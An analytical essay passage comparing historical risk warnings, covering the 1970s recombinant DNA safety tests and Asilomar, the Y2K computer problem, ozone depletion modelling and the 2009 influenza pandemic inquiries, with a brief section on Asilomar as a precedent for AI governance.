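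Researchers also needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. Mice that ate the DNA didn't become infected.

The main results appeared in *Science* in 1979.

| What the animals received | Result |
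|---|---|
| Mice: live bacteria carrying the viral DNA, fed or injected | No infections |
| Mice: injected bacterial virus carrying two joined copies of the viral DNA | Some infections |
| Newborn hamsters: injected live bacteria carrying the viral DNA | No tumours in 32 animals |
| Newborn hamsters: injected purified recombinant DNA, or bacterial virus with two joined copies | A few tumours |

The number of copies matters because polyoma DNA is a closed loop. A biologist has to cut the loop open to splice it into a carrier, and the cut usually disables the viral DNA. But an animal's cells can rebuild a whole loop from two copies joined end to end. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues concluded that growing the viral DNA in K-12 made it many orders of magnitude less active than the virus itself.

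Critics objected at the time that the tests covered only one virus in one weakened host, and that some of the animals had become infected or developed tumours after all. The historian Susan Wright later found a transcript of the meeting at which scientists had planned the tests. According to Grist, an environmental magazine, one of them admitted that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be the wrong direction politically. Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology."

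Grist also reports that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that no major journal published this. That is hard to reconcile with the hamster paper, published in *Science* in September 1979, which attributed the tumours to purified DNA and bacterial viruses, not live bacteria. The objection to the choice of host is much stronger, because a test with feeble bacteria can't show that robust ones would be harmless. The test does show that the experiments were safe when done as the guidelines required, which is a good reason to keep the guidelines but a weaker reason to drop them.

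The NIH had begun to relax the rules in December 1978, before these results were published. It relied more on the opinion of infection specialists and several years of work without an accident than on the results. In 1980 it moved most experiments with K-12 to the lowest level of containment.

### Was the alarm a mistake?

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and regretted it within months. On the second day at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. The evidence had changed very little. Watson later described the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, and in 1978 he wrote a piece called *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*.

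Watson was right that the danger was small, but in February 1975 he had no experiment to prove it. He also had a conflict of interest, because he directed Cold Spring Harbor, which studied the tumour viruses that the rules restricted most. By about 1978, other signatories could cite more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, and they had come to agree with him that their earlier fears were exaggerated.

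Wright and Sheldon Krimsky complain instead that the scientists worried about too few dangers. Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) describes interest groups competing to control the new technology. Krimsky, a sociologist who had sat on the Cambridge residents' board, wrote *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Both argue that molecular biologists defined the danger as accidental infection from a laboratory, which made it a technical problem that they were the natural people to solve. David Baltimore, who opened the Asilomar conference, said it would not deal with biological weapons or with altering human genes. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. The group's *Gene Implantation* complained that the 1974 committee consisted almost entirely of research directors.

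The conference also left out commerce. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, between the letter and the conference, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that the same experiments at Stanford inspired both fear and excitement. But the patent would earn money only if people used the technique, so its owners had a reason to play down the danger. Cohen was one of the few who voted against the Asilomar statement. Commercial interest therefore explains the pressure to relax the rules better than it explains the alarm.

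Wright and Krimsky's strongest point is about weapons. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar and would have made the discussion better informed. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force a month after the conference. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was secretly building a huge weapons programme, which went on to use genetic engineering to make disease bacteria resist antibiotics. A government creating resistant bacteria on purpose was a more serious danger than scientists creating them by accident, which the 1974 letter had asked them not to risk.

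Defenders of Asilomar reply that the caution was temporary and put little burden on research. The pause lasted about seven months for most researchers, and Genentech announced in 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin. The burden was greater for some. Baltimore complained to his university in 1977 that Cambridge forbade work the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere while they waited for their laboratory.

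The defenders also say that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first. *Pathogen Security*, an article on laboratory safety, makes this argument. Wright and Krimsky would agree that scientists avoided legislation this way but regard it as the problem. Berg later wrote that researchers had feared "crippling restrictions on molecular biology", a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing.

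That fear probably shaped how the scientists behaved at Asilomar, but it is a poor explanation for why they first became worried. Berg postponed his own experiment in 1971, when the controversy had not reached the public and there was no legislation to head off. He told Discover magazine many years later that writing the letter was "the only honest thing to do", but his conduct in 1971 is better evidence of his sincerity than his later recollection. He was sincere but mistaken about which experiments were dangerous. The warning still helped his profession keep control of its work, because that depended on how scientists and politicians responded to it, not on whether it was accurate.

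### Asilomar as a model for AI

AI researchers have borrowed the precedent. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar and published a list of AI principles named after the place. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the lasting legacy of the 1975 conference is its model of scientists governing themselves, not its particular rules. About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary. One of the organisers, the historian Luis Campos, told Michigan Public (2025) that the 1975 conference had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways. He has since said in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* that people weigh the promise and risk of new technologies in familiar ways even when the technologies differ.

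*Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on the use of AI in genomics, is more pessimistic. It attributes the relaxation of the Asilomar rules to competition. It claims that restraint works only when a technology has a substitute, when few people gain by defecting, or when regulators can control a bottleneck, and that AI meets none of these conditions. But it leaves out the evidence that K-12 was safer than biologists had feared, which was a good reason to relax the rules regardless of competition. Its claim that AI has no bottleneck regulators can control is also more convincing for scientists using AI tools than for companies training the largest models, which need scarce chips and enormous data centres.

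A greater difficulty in applying the precedent to AI is that the most serious warnings are about systems more capable than any that exist, which developers can't yet test. Rowe and Martin could make the organism that people feared, keep it in a sealed room and count the infected mice. AI developers can test in a similar way whether an existing model will attack a computer network.

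## The year 2000 computer problem

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, was a fault in programs that stored years as two digits and so could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong that day. The outcome would have looked much the same whether the danger was exaggerated or programmers had fixed a serious problem in time. Commentators who liken AI warnings to Y2K treat it as a false alarm.

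### How two digits could cause a failure

Computer storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing 1965 as 65. Most assumed that someone would replace their programs before the end of the century.

Suppose a program works out people's ages by subtracting the last two digits of their birth year from those of the current year. In 1999 it correctly calculates 99 − 65 = 34 for someone born in 1965. A year later it calculates 00 − 65 = −65. The program might crash or reject the record. If it has no space to store a minus sign, it might record the 35-year-old as 65, possibly without anyone noticing.

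The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. A quicker one, called windowing, kept two digits but changed how the program interpreted them. It might treat 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029, and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Neither repair was difficult, but programmers had to find every date calculation in millions of lines of old code. Many people also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment, which were much harder to inspect.

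### What people predicted

The Canadian computer consultant Peter de Jager brought the fault to wide attention in 1993 with his article "Doomsday 2000". Later forecasts ranged from billing errors to social collapse. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's special committee on Y2K, said he didn't know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70 per cent.

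The Independent reported a prediction that half of companies would not finish their repairs in time and 10 per cent would go out of business. Mike Smith, a professor of general practice in London, said that up to 1,500 deaths might be attributed to the bug, according to HSJ's *Year 2000 and Healthcare Computing*. The Christian fundamentalist writer Gary North expected the end of modern society.

Other officials worried more about the alarm than about the computer fault. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. Bennett's committee similarly warned in its February 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, that a loss of faith in banks and investments could "throw the economy into turmoil" even without major failures.

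### Who estimated the cost, and who was selling repairs

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collects several estimates of what the repairs cost.

| Source of estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | About $100 billion | – |
| International Data Corporation, a market research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
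| Gartner Group, a technology consultancy | $150–225 billion | – |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |

Gartner advised companies about Y2K, and the top of its range is more than twice the Commerce Department's figure. But all the estimates were rough, because many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code, and some of the money paid for new equipment that they would soon have bought anyway. Sceptics also have a reason to cite the largest figures, since a higher total makes the waste look worse.

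Plenty of firms gained from the alarm. The chief executive of one software company, Prove It 2000, said that hospitals were cancelling operations because their computers didn't recognise sterile supplies with a use-by date of 2000. The Herald's *Computer 2000 bug beginning to bite at NHS* reports that his company had also paid for a survey in which over a third of the health service organisations had spent nothing on the problem. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but two-digit dates would produce exactly the fault he described.

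*Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000) records that within a week of the new year, some people were saying that computer consultants had invented the whole scare. The economist John Quiggin, who had argued before the date that the danger was exaggerated, doesn't accept this. In *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), he writes that the people who profited amplified an already well-developed concern and did not lobby extensively for repair programmes.

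He gives more weight to managers' fear of blame. A manager who advised waiting for computers to fail would get little credit for saving money, but if something important broke, would probably be fired and might lose a lawsuit. A manager who repaired everything ran almost no risk, because they could always credit the repairs if January passed quietly. On this account, people overspent to protect themselves, which didn't require anyone to lie about the danger.

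### What failed

The Senate committee listed hundreds of failures around the world, most of them minor and quickly fixed. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, arrived a day late. Around 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a court in Bari, Italy, lost its data for 1999. Seven US nuclear power plants had small faults in systems that did not affect safety.

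This list probably includes some ordinary breakdowns, because the committee could not verify every incident or show that Y2K had caused it. The list is also incomplete, because companies and governments had no reason to publicize their failures. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no failures to an international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had found some in those countries.

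One of the worst American failures was in a spy satellite system. The military kept control of the satellites but could not process their data on the ground for several hours, according to a Pentagon briefing in the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *January 2000 News* (2000). The Pentagon denied a *Chicago Tribune* report that the breakdown had nearly blinded photographic satellites for almost three days, according to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*. The Y2K repair itself caused the failure. Technicians had tested each part of the new software but never the whole system, because that would have meant shutting down a critical computer, FAS (2000) reports.

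The failure with the gravest known consequences happened at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. Its laboratory had a program that used blood tests and a pregnant woman's age to estimate the chance that her child would have Down's syndrome. The risk rises with age, and from January 2000 the program calculated ages wrongly. It classed as low-risk 158 women who should have been offered further tests, according to Chozos's thesis *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, which draws on the official inquiry.

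A senior nurse at another hospital noticed within two weeks that too few high-risk results were coming back. She called the laboratory several times, but the colleague who had done its Y2K tests assured staff that the program was fine. A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern in the spring. The laboratory didn't notice the fault until late May, when a technician corrected a mother's date of birth and the calculated risk did not change. Staff then examined the software and found and repaired the bug in 37 minutes.

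Two of the women had late abortions. Chozos reports that two others gave birth to children with Down's syndrome, but The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports four such births and 150 wrong results.

### Was the money wasted?

Quiggin thinks most of it was. His main evidence is that countries and organisations that did little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries had not prepared either, but they reopened in January with few difficulties.

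He argues that, because people already knew how to cope with unreliable computers, most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", which means repairing a program only after it goes wrong. He also thinks the evidence was clear by the middle of 1999, because many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year by then and no critical system had failed. Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000, so if there were none in 1999, there should be none in 2000. This inference is too simple, since an accounting program that looks ahead to the next financial year may fail earlier than a machine that checks today's date. But the lack of critical failures by mid-1999 was still a reason to expect milder problems in 2000.

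Quiggin was right about embedded chips. He pointed out that a chip that depended on the correct date would fail whenever someone changed its battery, so engineers had good reason not to design equipment that way. In late 1998 forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of chips to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 lowered the forecast to 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. The most frightening predictions, of power stations and factories stopping at midnight, depended heavily on those chips failing.

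The Senate committee nevertheless judged the spending necessary. It had urged organisations to prepare for nearly two years, so it was partly judging its own work. But it gave several reasons why late starters did well. They could use diagnostic tools and lessons that American companies had already paid for. Multinational corporations repaired their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Countries short of time repaired their most important systems, put extra staff on duty or simply set computer clocks back. The committee also admitted that it had known little about how much other countries relied on computers.

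Quiggin finds it absurd to say that Italy escaped because it had too few computers. He adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more, because the fault was most common in old code. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and borrow other people's repairs, if late starters could do that.

That last question is a good one to ask about Australia, but anyone who asks it accepts that somebody had to do the repairs. Borrowing also worked better for some systems than for others. An Italian company that used a popular accounting package could install the maker's corrected version without knowing anything about Y2K. It could not borrow a repair for a program that its own staff had written in 1975, or for a chip in one of its pumps.

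Fix on failure also has a weakness, because it depends on people noticing the failure. The error was easy to see when a video shop in New York state billed a customer $91,250 for a rental that appeared to be a century overdue. In Sheffield, the wrong results looked normal, and staff needed nearly five months to discover a fault that took 37 minutes to repair. Quiggin would have exempted critical systems that must run continuously, but his exemption wouldn't have covered the Sheffield program, which only had to process blood tests in batches.

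### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Comparing whole countries can't show much about whether the repairs were needed, because countries differed in their computers as well as their spending on repairs. Comparing repaired systems with similar unrepaired ones is more informative.

| Observation | If most repairs were unnecessary | If repairs prevented serious harm | What people found |
|---|---|---|---|
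| The same program with and without its update | Both work, or the old one makes trivial errors | The old one stops doing something essential | Old versions failed in several cases, mostly with limited effects |
| Old programs tested with the clock set to 2000 | Few important errors | Many important errors | Many organisations ran such tests, but there is no good public count |
| Tests of embedded chips | Very few fail | Many fail | About 1 in 100,000 expected to fail |
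| Failure rates in similar firms in high- and low-spending countries | About the same | Higher where firms spent less | No reliable comparison |

The Senate committee's list includes some failures in systems that had not been updated. Shops that had not installed a free update to their card-payment software charged customers twice. A trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an update couldn't open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings that had not received an upgrade from the American manufacturer Johnson Controls. These cases show that the fault was real and that the updates worked, but that a firm could often survive without them for a few days. They are weaker evidence about banks or telephone networks, whose owners had mostly finished their repairs.

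The list also includes malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France, and surveys that found computer failures at about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain, which had a much larger repair campaign. A lower rate in Britain is what we would expect if repairs helped. However, the committee doesn't explain how the figures were collected, so the difference may come from the questions asked or the choice of firms.

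Later accounts have not settled how much damage the bug would have done. In an article republished by Gulf Times, the software engineer Martyn Thomas, who had worked on Y2K for the consultancy Deloitte, wrote 20 years later that the repairs had prevented tens of thousands of failures, though he conceded that some suppliers took advantage. The historian of technology Zachary Loeb also argued in the *Washington Post* in 2019 that the work had averted a disaster. In 2020 Dylan Mulvin, a historian of media and computing, traced the politics of the Y2K Act, a 1999 US law that temporarily limited lawsuits over the bug. By his account, technology companies also gained from the alarm, but he doesn't measure how much damage the bug would have done. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin complains in *Y2K* that there was almost no peer-reviewed research on how serious the problem was or on the costs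 and benefits of other responses.

The evidence suggests that the fault in business software was real and worth repairing where failure would be costly or hard to notice. It also suggests that the danger from embedded chips was greatly overstated and that many small organisations could have waited. How much of the total spending was wasted remains unknown.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

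Y2K is the standard example of a self-defeating warning, one that looks false afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the harm. January 2000 would have been quiet whether repairs had averted a real danger or there had never been any danger, so the quiet by itself is almost no evidence either way. People who cite it as proof that Y2K was a hoax ignore the repairs.

People whose warnings don't come true can always claim that their advice prevented the disaster, even when it didn't. That defence is valid only for a forecast of what would happen if people did nothing. John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K work, made that kind of claim in January 2000, when he said that the world as people knew it would have ended if work had stopped two years earlier. The quiet new year doesn't prove him wrong, because the work continued, but the evidence about chips makes his claim look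 exaggerated.

Other forecasters predicted trouble despite the repairs, or in places that had not made them. The forecast that half of companies would miss the deadline and a tenth would go out of business was wrong. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British group promoting Y2K repairs, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year because their preparations were poor. Nothing happened there that would have justified staying away. Taskforce 2000 had called those preparations inadequate, so it can't credit them for the outcome unless the countries did far more in the last few weeks than anyone knew.

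### Ozone: a case where scientists could calculate the avoided harm

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later phased them out. The ozone layer did not collapse, so a sceptic could claim that the danger was manufactured, as with Y2K.

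In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) used a computer model to simulate an atmosphere in which nobody regulated CFCs and emissions of ozone-destroying gases kept growing by about 3 per cent a year. In the model, the world had lost two-thirds of its 1980 ozone by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell to almost nothing by 2058. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States.

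Scientists have good reasons to trust the main result. Chemists had measured the relevant reactions in laboratories, and instruments had recorded both the build-up of CFCs and the loss of ozone. The hole over Antarctica, reported in 1985, showed that the harm had already begun. The size of the avoided disaster is less certain, because it depends on the assumed growth in emissions, and companies might have cut back without a treaty. *It's official*, a post on a geology blog, notes that the model leaves out the warming of the sea surface by the extra CFCs and some chemical effects of stronger ultraviolet light lower in the atmosphere.

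Nobody could make an equivalent calculation for Y2K, because the date fault was scattered through millions of programs that different people had written for different purposes, whereas CFCs mix through one atmosphere and follow the same chemistry everywhere. Investigators could still have kept a random sample of unrepaired programs, run them on isolated computers with the clock set to 2000, and counted how many failed and how badly. That would have cost a tiny fraction of what the repairs did and given a much better answer than the debate over Italy.

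## The 2009 influenza pandemic

In 2009 a new influenza virus, swine flu, spread around the world within weeks. It killed far fewer people than planners had feared, and many governments were left with unwanted vaccine. Politicians then accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of declaring a fake pandemic to benefit drug companies. Few claims that a crisis was manufactured get a formal investigation, but this one got two, and investigators in the second had access to the WHO's internal documents.

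### From the first cases to phase 6

The first known outbreaks were in Mexico and the United States. On 25 April 2009 Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, consulted an Emergency Committee of outside experts and declared an international public health emergency. The WHO's pandemic alert scale ran up to phase 6. Phase 5 meant the virus was spreading between people in at least two countries of one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, also required sustained outbreaks in a second region. When Chan announced phase 5 on 29 April, nine countries had confirmed 148 cases, according to the WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of a review committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg. She declared phase 6 on 11 June, when 74 countries had confirmed cases.

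Phase 6 described how widely the virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Chan said that day that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity and that most patients recovered quickly, often without treatment. But governments had based their pandemic plans largely on H5N1, a bird flu that killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) explains that after the bird flu scare some European governments had also signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers, to take effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. The declaration therefore triggered purchases that officials had planned with a deadlier disease in mind.

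In May 2009 nobody knew how lethal the new virus was. By 18 May Mexico had confirmed 3,103 cases and 68 deaths (about 2.2 per cent), while the United States had confirmed 5,123 cases and 5 deaths (about 0.1 per cent). Mexican doctors had probably tested mainly people who were already very ill, which would make the virus look deadlier than it was. A study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals found that 58 became critically ill and that 41 per cent of those died. Governments that wanted vaccine by winter could not wait for better figures, because manufacturers needed about five months to develop and make it.

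In July the British government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, which assumed that 30 per cent of the population would fall ill and 0.35 per cent of those would die. By January 2010 Britain had recorded 360 deaths, and an official review later put the total at 457. Flynn writes that the government had expected about 65,000 deaths, but a worst case is meant to be worse than the probable outcome. American politicians also mistook a worst case for a forecast when they counted the missiles the Soviets *could* build. Still, the British figure was about 140 times the recorded total, and a government that publishes such a number without saying how likely it is can expect newspapers to report it as a prediction.

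France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, cancelled 50 million of them and had vaccinated only 5.7 million people by March 2010. It spent €365 million on the vaccines. Part of the surplus across Europe arose because many governments had expected each person to need two doses, but trials later showed that one was usually enough.

### The accusation

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor, sat in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), where members of 47 national parliaments meet. In December 2009 he proposed an inquiry under the title "Faked pandemics". The Assembly's health committee assigned the inquiry to Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, who held two public hearings and visited the WHO in Geneva.

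Flynn shows that drug companies gained from the pandemic, citing a JP Morgan estimate that vaccine sales would bring them $7 billion to $10 billion in profits. Ewa Kopacz, Poland's health minister, told one of his hearings that companies wanted two to three times the price of seasonal flu vaccine and expected her government to accept liability for side effects. She refused to buy the pandemic vaccine. Her testimony is good evidence that the companies demanded favorable terms once there was a pandemic, but it doesn't show that they had any part in declaring one.

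Flynn's report is milder on that point than Wodarg's title. He refers to the industry's "possible influence" and complains that the WHO would not name the members of the Emergency Committee, so he could not check for it. He was less careful in public, calling the outbreak "a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmaTimes' *Pharma slammed over "the pandemic that never was"*. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010) reports that the Assembly endorsed his conclusions by 60 votes to one on 24 June 2010. The adopted text, PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), criticised European and national health authorities as well as the WHO.

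*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010), by the journalists Cohen and Carter in the *BMJ*, reported more damaging evidence. Fred Hayden, an influenza specialist, had written the annex to the WHO's 2004 guidelines that advised governments to stockpile antiviral drugs. He confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, who wrote two other annexes, had also taken money from companies that made flu drugs. All three said or implied that they had filled in the WHO's declaration forms, and Monto and Nicholson had disclosed their ties in medical journals. The WHO did not publish any of these ties with the guidelines, and Chan's office refused to release the forms.

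Cohen and Carter also found reasons to doubt that the drugs worked well. In 1999 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, a rival to oseltamivir, because it seemed to work no better than a placebo in patients who were also taking medicines such as paracetamol. The agency's managers approved it anyway. Michael Elashoff, the statistician who had reviewed the data, said they wanted something on the market in case of a pandemic. If he is right, fear of a pandemic helped bring zanamivir to market before anyone cited drug sales as the reason for that fear. Researchers at the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, eventually obtained the full trial reports for oseltamivir. In 2014 they concluded that it shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

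The case that experts with industry ties oversold a remedy is fairly strong. Writing in the *BMJ*, Cohen and Carter also asked whether drug companies had supporters on the Emergency Committee who pressed for a declaration to trigger the vaccine contracts. The declaration on 11 June did trigger some contracts, but several of the biggest customers had already ordered, which weakens that theory. PharmiWeb, a pharmaceutical news site, reports that journalists at *Nature* found that Britain, France and Canada had placed large orders well before that date, and that Cohen and Carter conceded the point.

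### Whether the WHO changed the definition

Until 4 May 2009, a page on the WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". That day, five weeks before the WHO declared a pandemic, staff removed the phrase without announcing the change, and the new text allowed for mild pandemics. Wodarg testified that only a changed definition had made the declaration possible.

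The WHO replied that its formal criteria had always come from its guidance documents of 1999, 2005 and 2009, not from the web page. It quoted these documents in written answers to Flynn. Under the 2005 version a pandemic required "increased and sustained transmission in general population", with no condition about severity. The 2009 version replaced this with a more precise test of geographical spread. The WHO posted it on 25 April, the day the Emergency Committee first met, but had begun the revision long before anyone knew of the virus. On this evidence Wodarg was wrong, because the virus would also have met the 2005 criteria.

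The 1999 version is more awkward for the WHO. It required signs that "serious morbidity and mortality is likely in at least one segment of the population". The WHO told Flynn that this did not make severity a requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the wording. The virus may have met this requirement anyway, given how many young adults fell seriously ill, and the WHO had dropped the wording four years earlier. But its claim that it had never changed anything of substance was too strong.

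The WHO's review committee accepted that staff had edited the web page because its frightening phrase was about H5N1, but said that an unannounced change at such a moment invited suspicion. The phase scale was a more serious problem. Klaus Stöhr, who had run the WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, told either Flynn's inquiry or the press during it that phase 6 was meant to make governments start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not".

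Flynn also quotes him as saying that, in hindsight, the WHO did not need to move to phase 6 so early, and that it missed signs from the southern hemisphere's winter that the disease was mild.

### Fineberg's review

Fineberg had studied a similar episode. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine influenza virus, and President Gerald Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials stopped in December, after some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The virus had never spread beyond the base. In a 1978 study for the government, Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt blamed experts' overconfidence rather than corruption. Flynn, who welcomed Fineberg's appointment, quotes their warning that expert panels tend towards "group think".

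The review was not fully independent, because the WHO had set it up. Cohen and Carter note that 13 of its 29 members came from the same WHO roster of experts as the Emergency Committee. John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, was at first one of the reviewers but later resigned from the review. But Fineberg's committee held its hearings in front of journalists and took evidence from Flynn, from the editor of the *BMJ*, and from executives of Roche, Novartis and Sanofi. Unlike Flynn, it also had unrestricted access to the WHO's internal documents.

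The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions or tried to, and added that no critic had produced any direct evidence. Chan had already denied it in a letter quoted by Mara (2010), in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*, but anyone would expect her to. The timing of the declaration is better evidence, because an organisation working for vaccine makers would have had a reason to hurry. According to the committee, the WHO delayed phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. Flynn's own report says that Britain, China, Japan and others had urged it to be cautious.

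Interviews and documents are more likely to reveal a bribe than a shared outlook. An expert who has worked with a company's researchers for years may come to favour its drugs without anyone asking him to. The committee's finding is therefore more reassuring about the declaration of 2009 than about the stockpiling advice of 2004. The committee preferred another explanation for the WHO's conduct, that public health officials would rather do too much than too little. Keiji Fukuda, Chan's adviser on the pandemic, similarly told Flynn that he preferred a moderate pandemic with ample vaccine to a severe one without enough. People who think this way will tend to overestimate dangers even if nobody pays them to, as the analysts who counted Soviet missiles did.

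The committee criticised the WHO on several points. The WHO had no consistent measure of how severe the pandemic was. It consulted only three members of the Emergency Committee before moving to phase 5, and it stopped holding routine press conferences after declaring phase 6. Critics began accusing it of serving the drug industry in July 2009, and the WHO took almost five months to answer. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who studies how people understand risk, told Cohen and Carter that the WHO had also failed to communicate uncertainty. He said it kept to an estimate of 2 billion cases even after a winter in Australia and New Zealand in which only one or two people in a thousand were infected. That rate probably misses most mild infections, but the WHO could have explained this.

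### Disclosure as a remedy

The WHO said it kept the Emergency Committee's names secret to protect members from outside pressure. It published them in August 2010, when the pandemic was over. Five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, but the WHO had judged none serious enough to exclude anyone. At least one of the sums was small. Monto had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from GlaxoSmithKline, a vaccine maker, during part of 2009. Meanwhile, the secrecy had let people imagine much worse, and it had also hurt experts outside the committee. David Salisbury, who chaired a separate WHO vaccine committee whose members were public, said journalists had abused his colleagues over decisions they hadn't made.

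Publishing the interests earlier would have let governments seek a second opinion on the stockpiling advice, but the advice would have been just as biased. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid some advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even higher estimates than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

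Fineberg told Cohen and Carter that disclosure may be enough for a journal article but not for expert judgement that shapes policy. Barbara Mintzes, who studied drug promotion at the University of British Columbia, proposed letting committees consult experts with industry ties but not appoint them. Nicholson objected that companies and the people who work with them have some of the most relevant information. Mintzes's proposal mostly answers that objection, since a committee can hear from these experts without giving them a vote. The proposal is harder to apply in a small field where most of the leading specialists have run trials for drug companies.

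PACE wanted health authorities to publish every expert's declaration of interests and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest from sensitive decisions. It also suggested a public fund for independent research, which drug companies might have to pay into. Fineberg's committee was less strict. It wanted the WHO to publish experts' interests when proposing to appoint them, invite public comment, and set clear rules for disqualification and exceptions.

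### How many people died

By May 2010 laboratories had confirmed just over 18,000 deaths worldwide. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* explains that comparing this figure with the death tolls of earlier pandemics is misleading, because researchers had estimated those tolls from the total number of extra deaths. Most people who die of influenza are never tested for it, especially in poor countries.

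Two later studies estimated global deaths from the 2009 pandemic. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues (2012) combined rates of illness from 12 countries with the risk of death in five rich ones, then raised the figures for regions where more people die of chest infections. Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, used death records. Their data covered 20 countries with 35 per cent of the world's population, according to *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza*, and they extrapolated to the rest. National studies such as *Estimating Influenza Deaths in Canada, 1992–2009* and the Dutch *Comparing Pandemic to Seasonal Influenza Mortality* had less need to extrapolate.

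| Place and study | Confirmed deaths | Estimated pandemic deaths | Estimated deaths in an average flu season |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, Dawood and colleagues | About 18,500 | 151,700–575,400 in the first year | – |
| World, Simonsen and colleagues | About 18,500 | 123,000–203,000 from April to December 2009, respiratory only | 148,000–249,000, respiratory only |
| Canada | 428 | 740 | – |
| Netherlands | – | 612 | 1,956 |

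The two global estimates are closer than they look because Dawood and colleagues included deaths from heart disease and stroke. Their central figure for respiratory deaths alone was about 201,000, near the top of the 2013 study's range. The 2013 study had a co-author who worked for the WHO, which had an interest in a high number, but the two teams used quite different methods and both found roughly ten times as many deaths as laboratories had confirmed.

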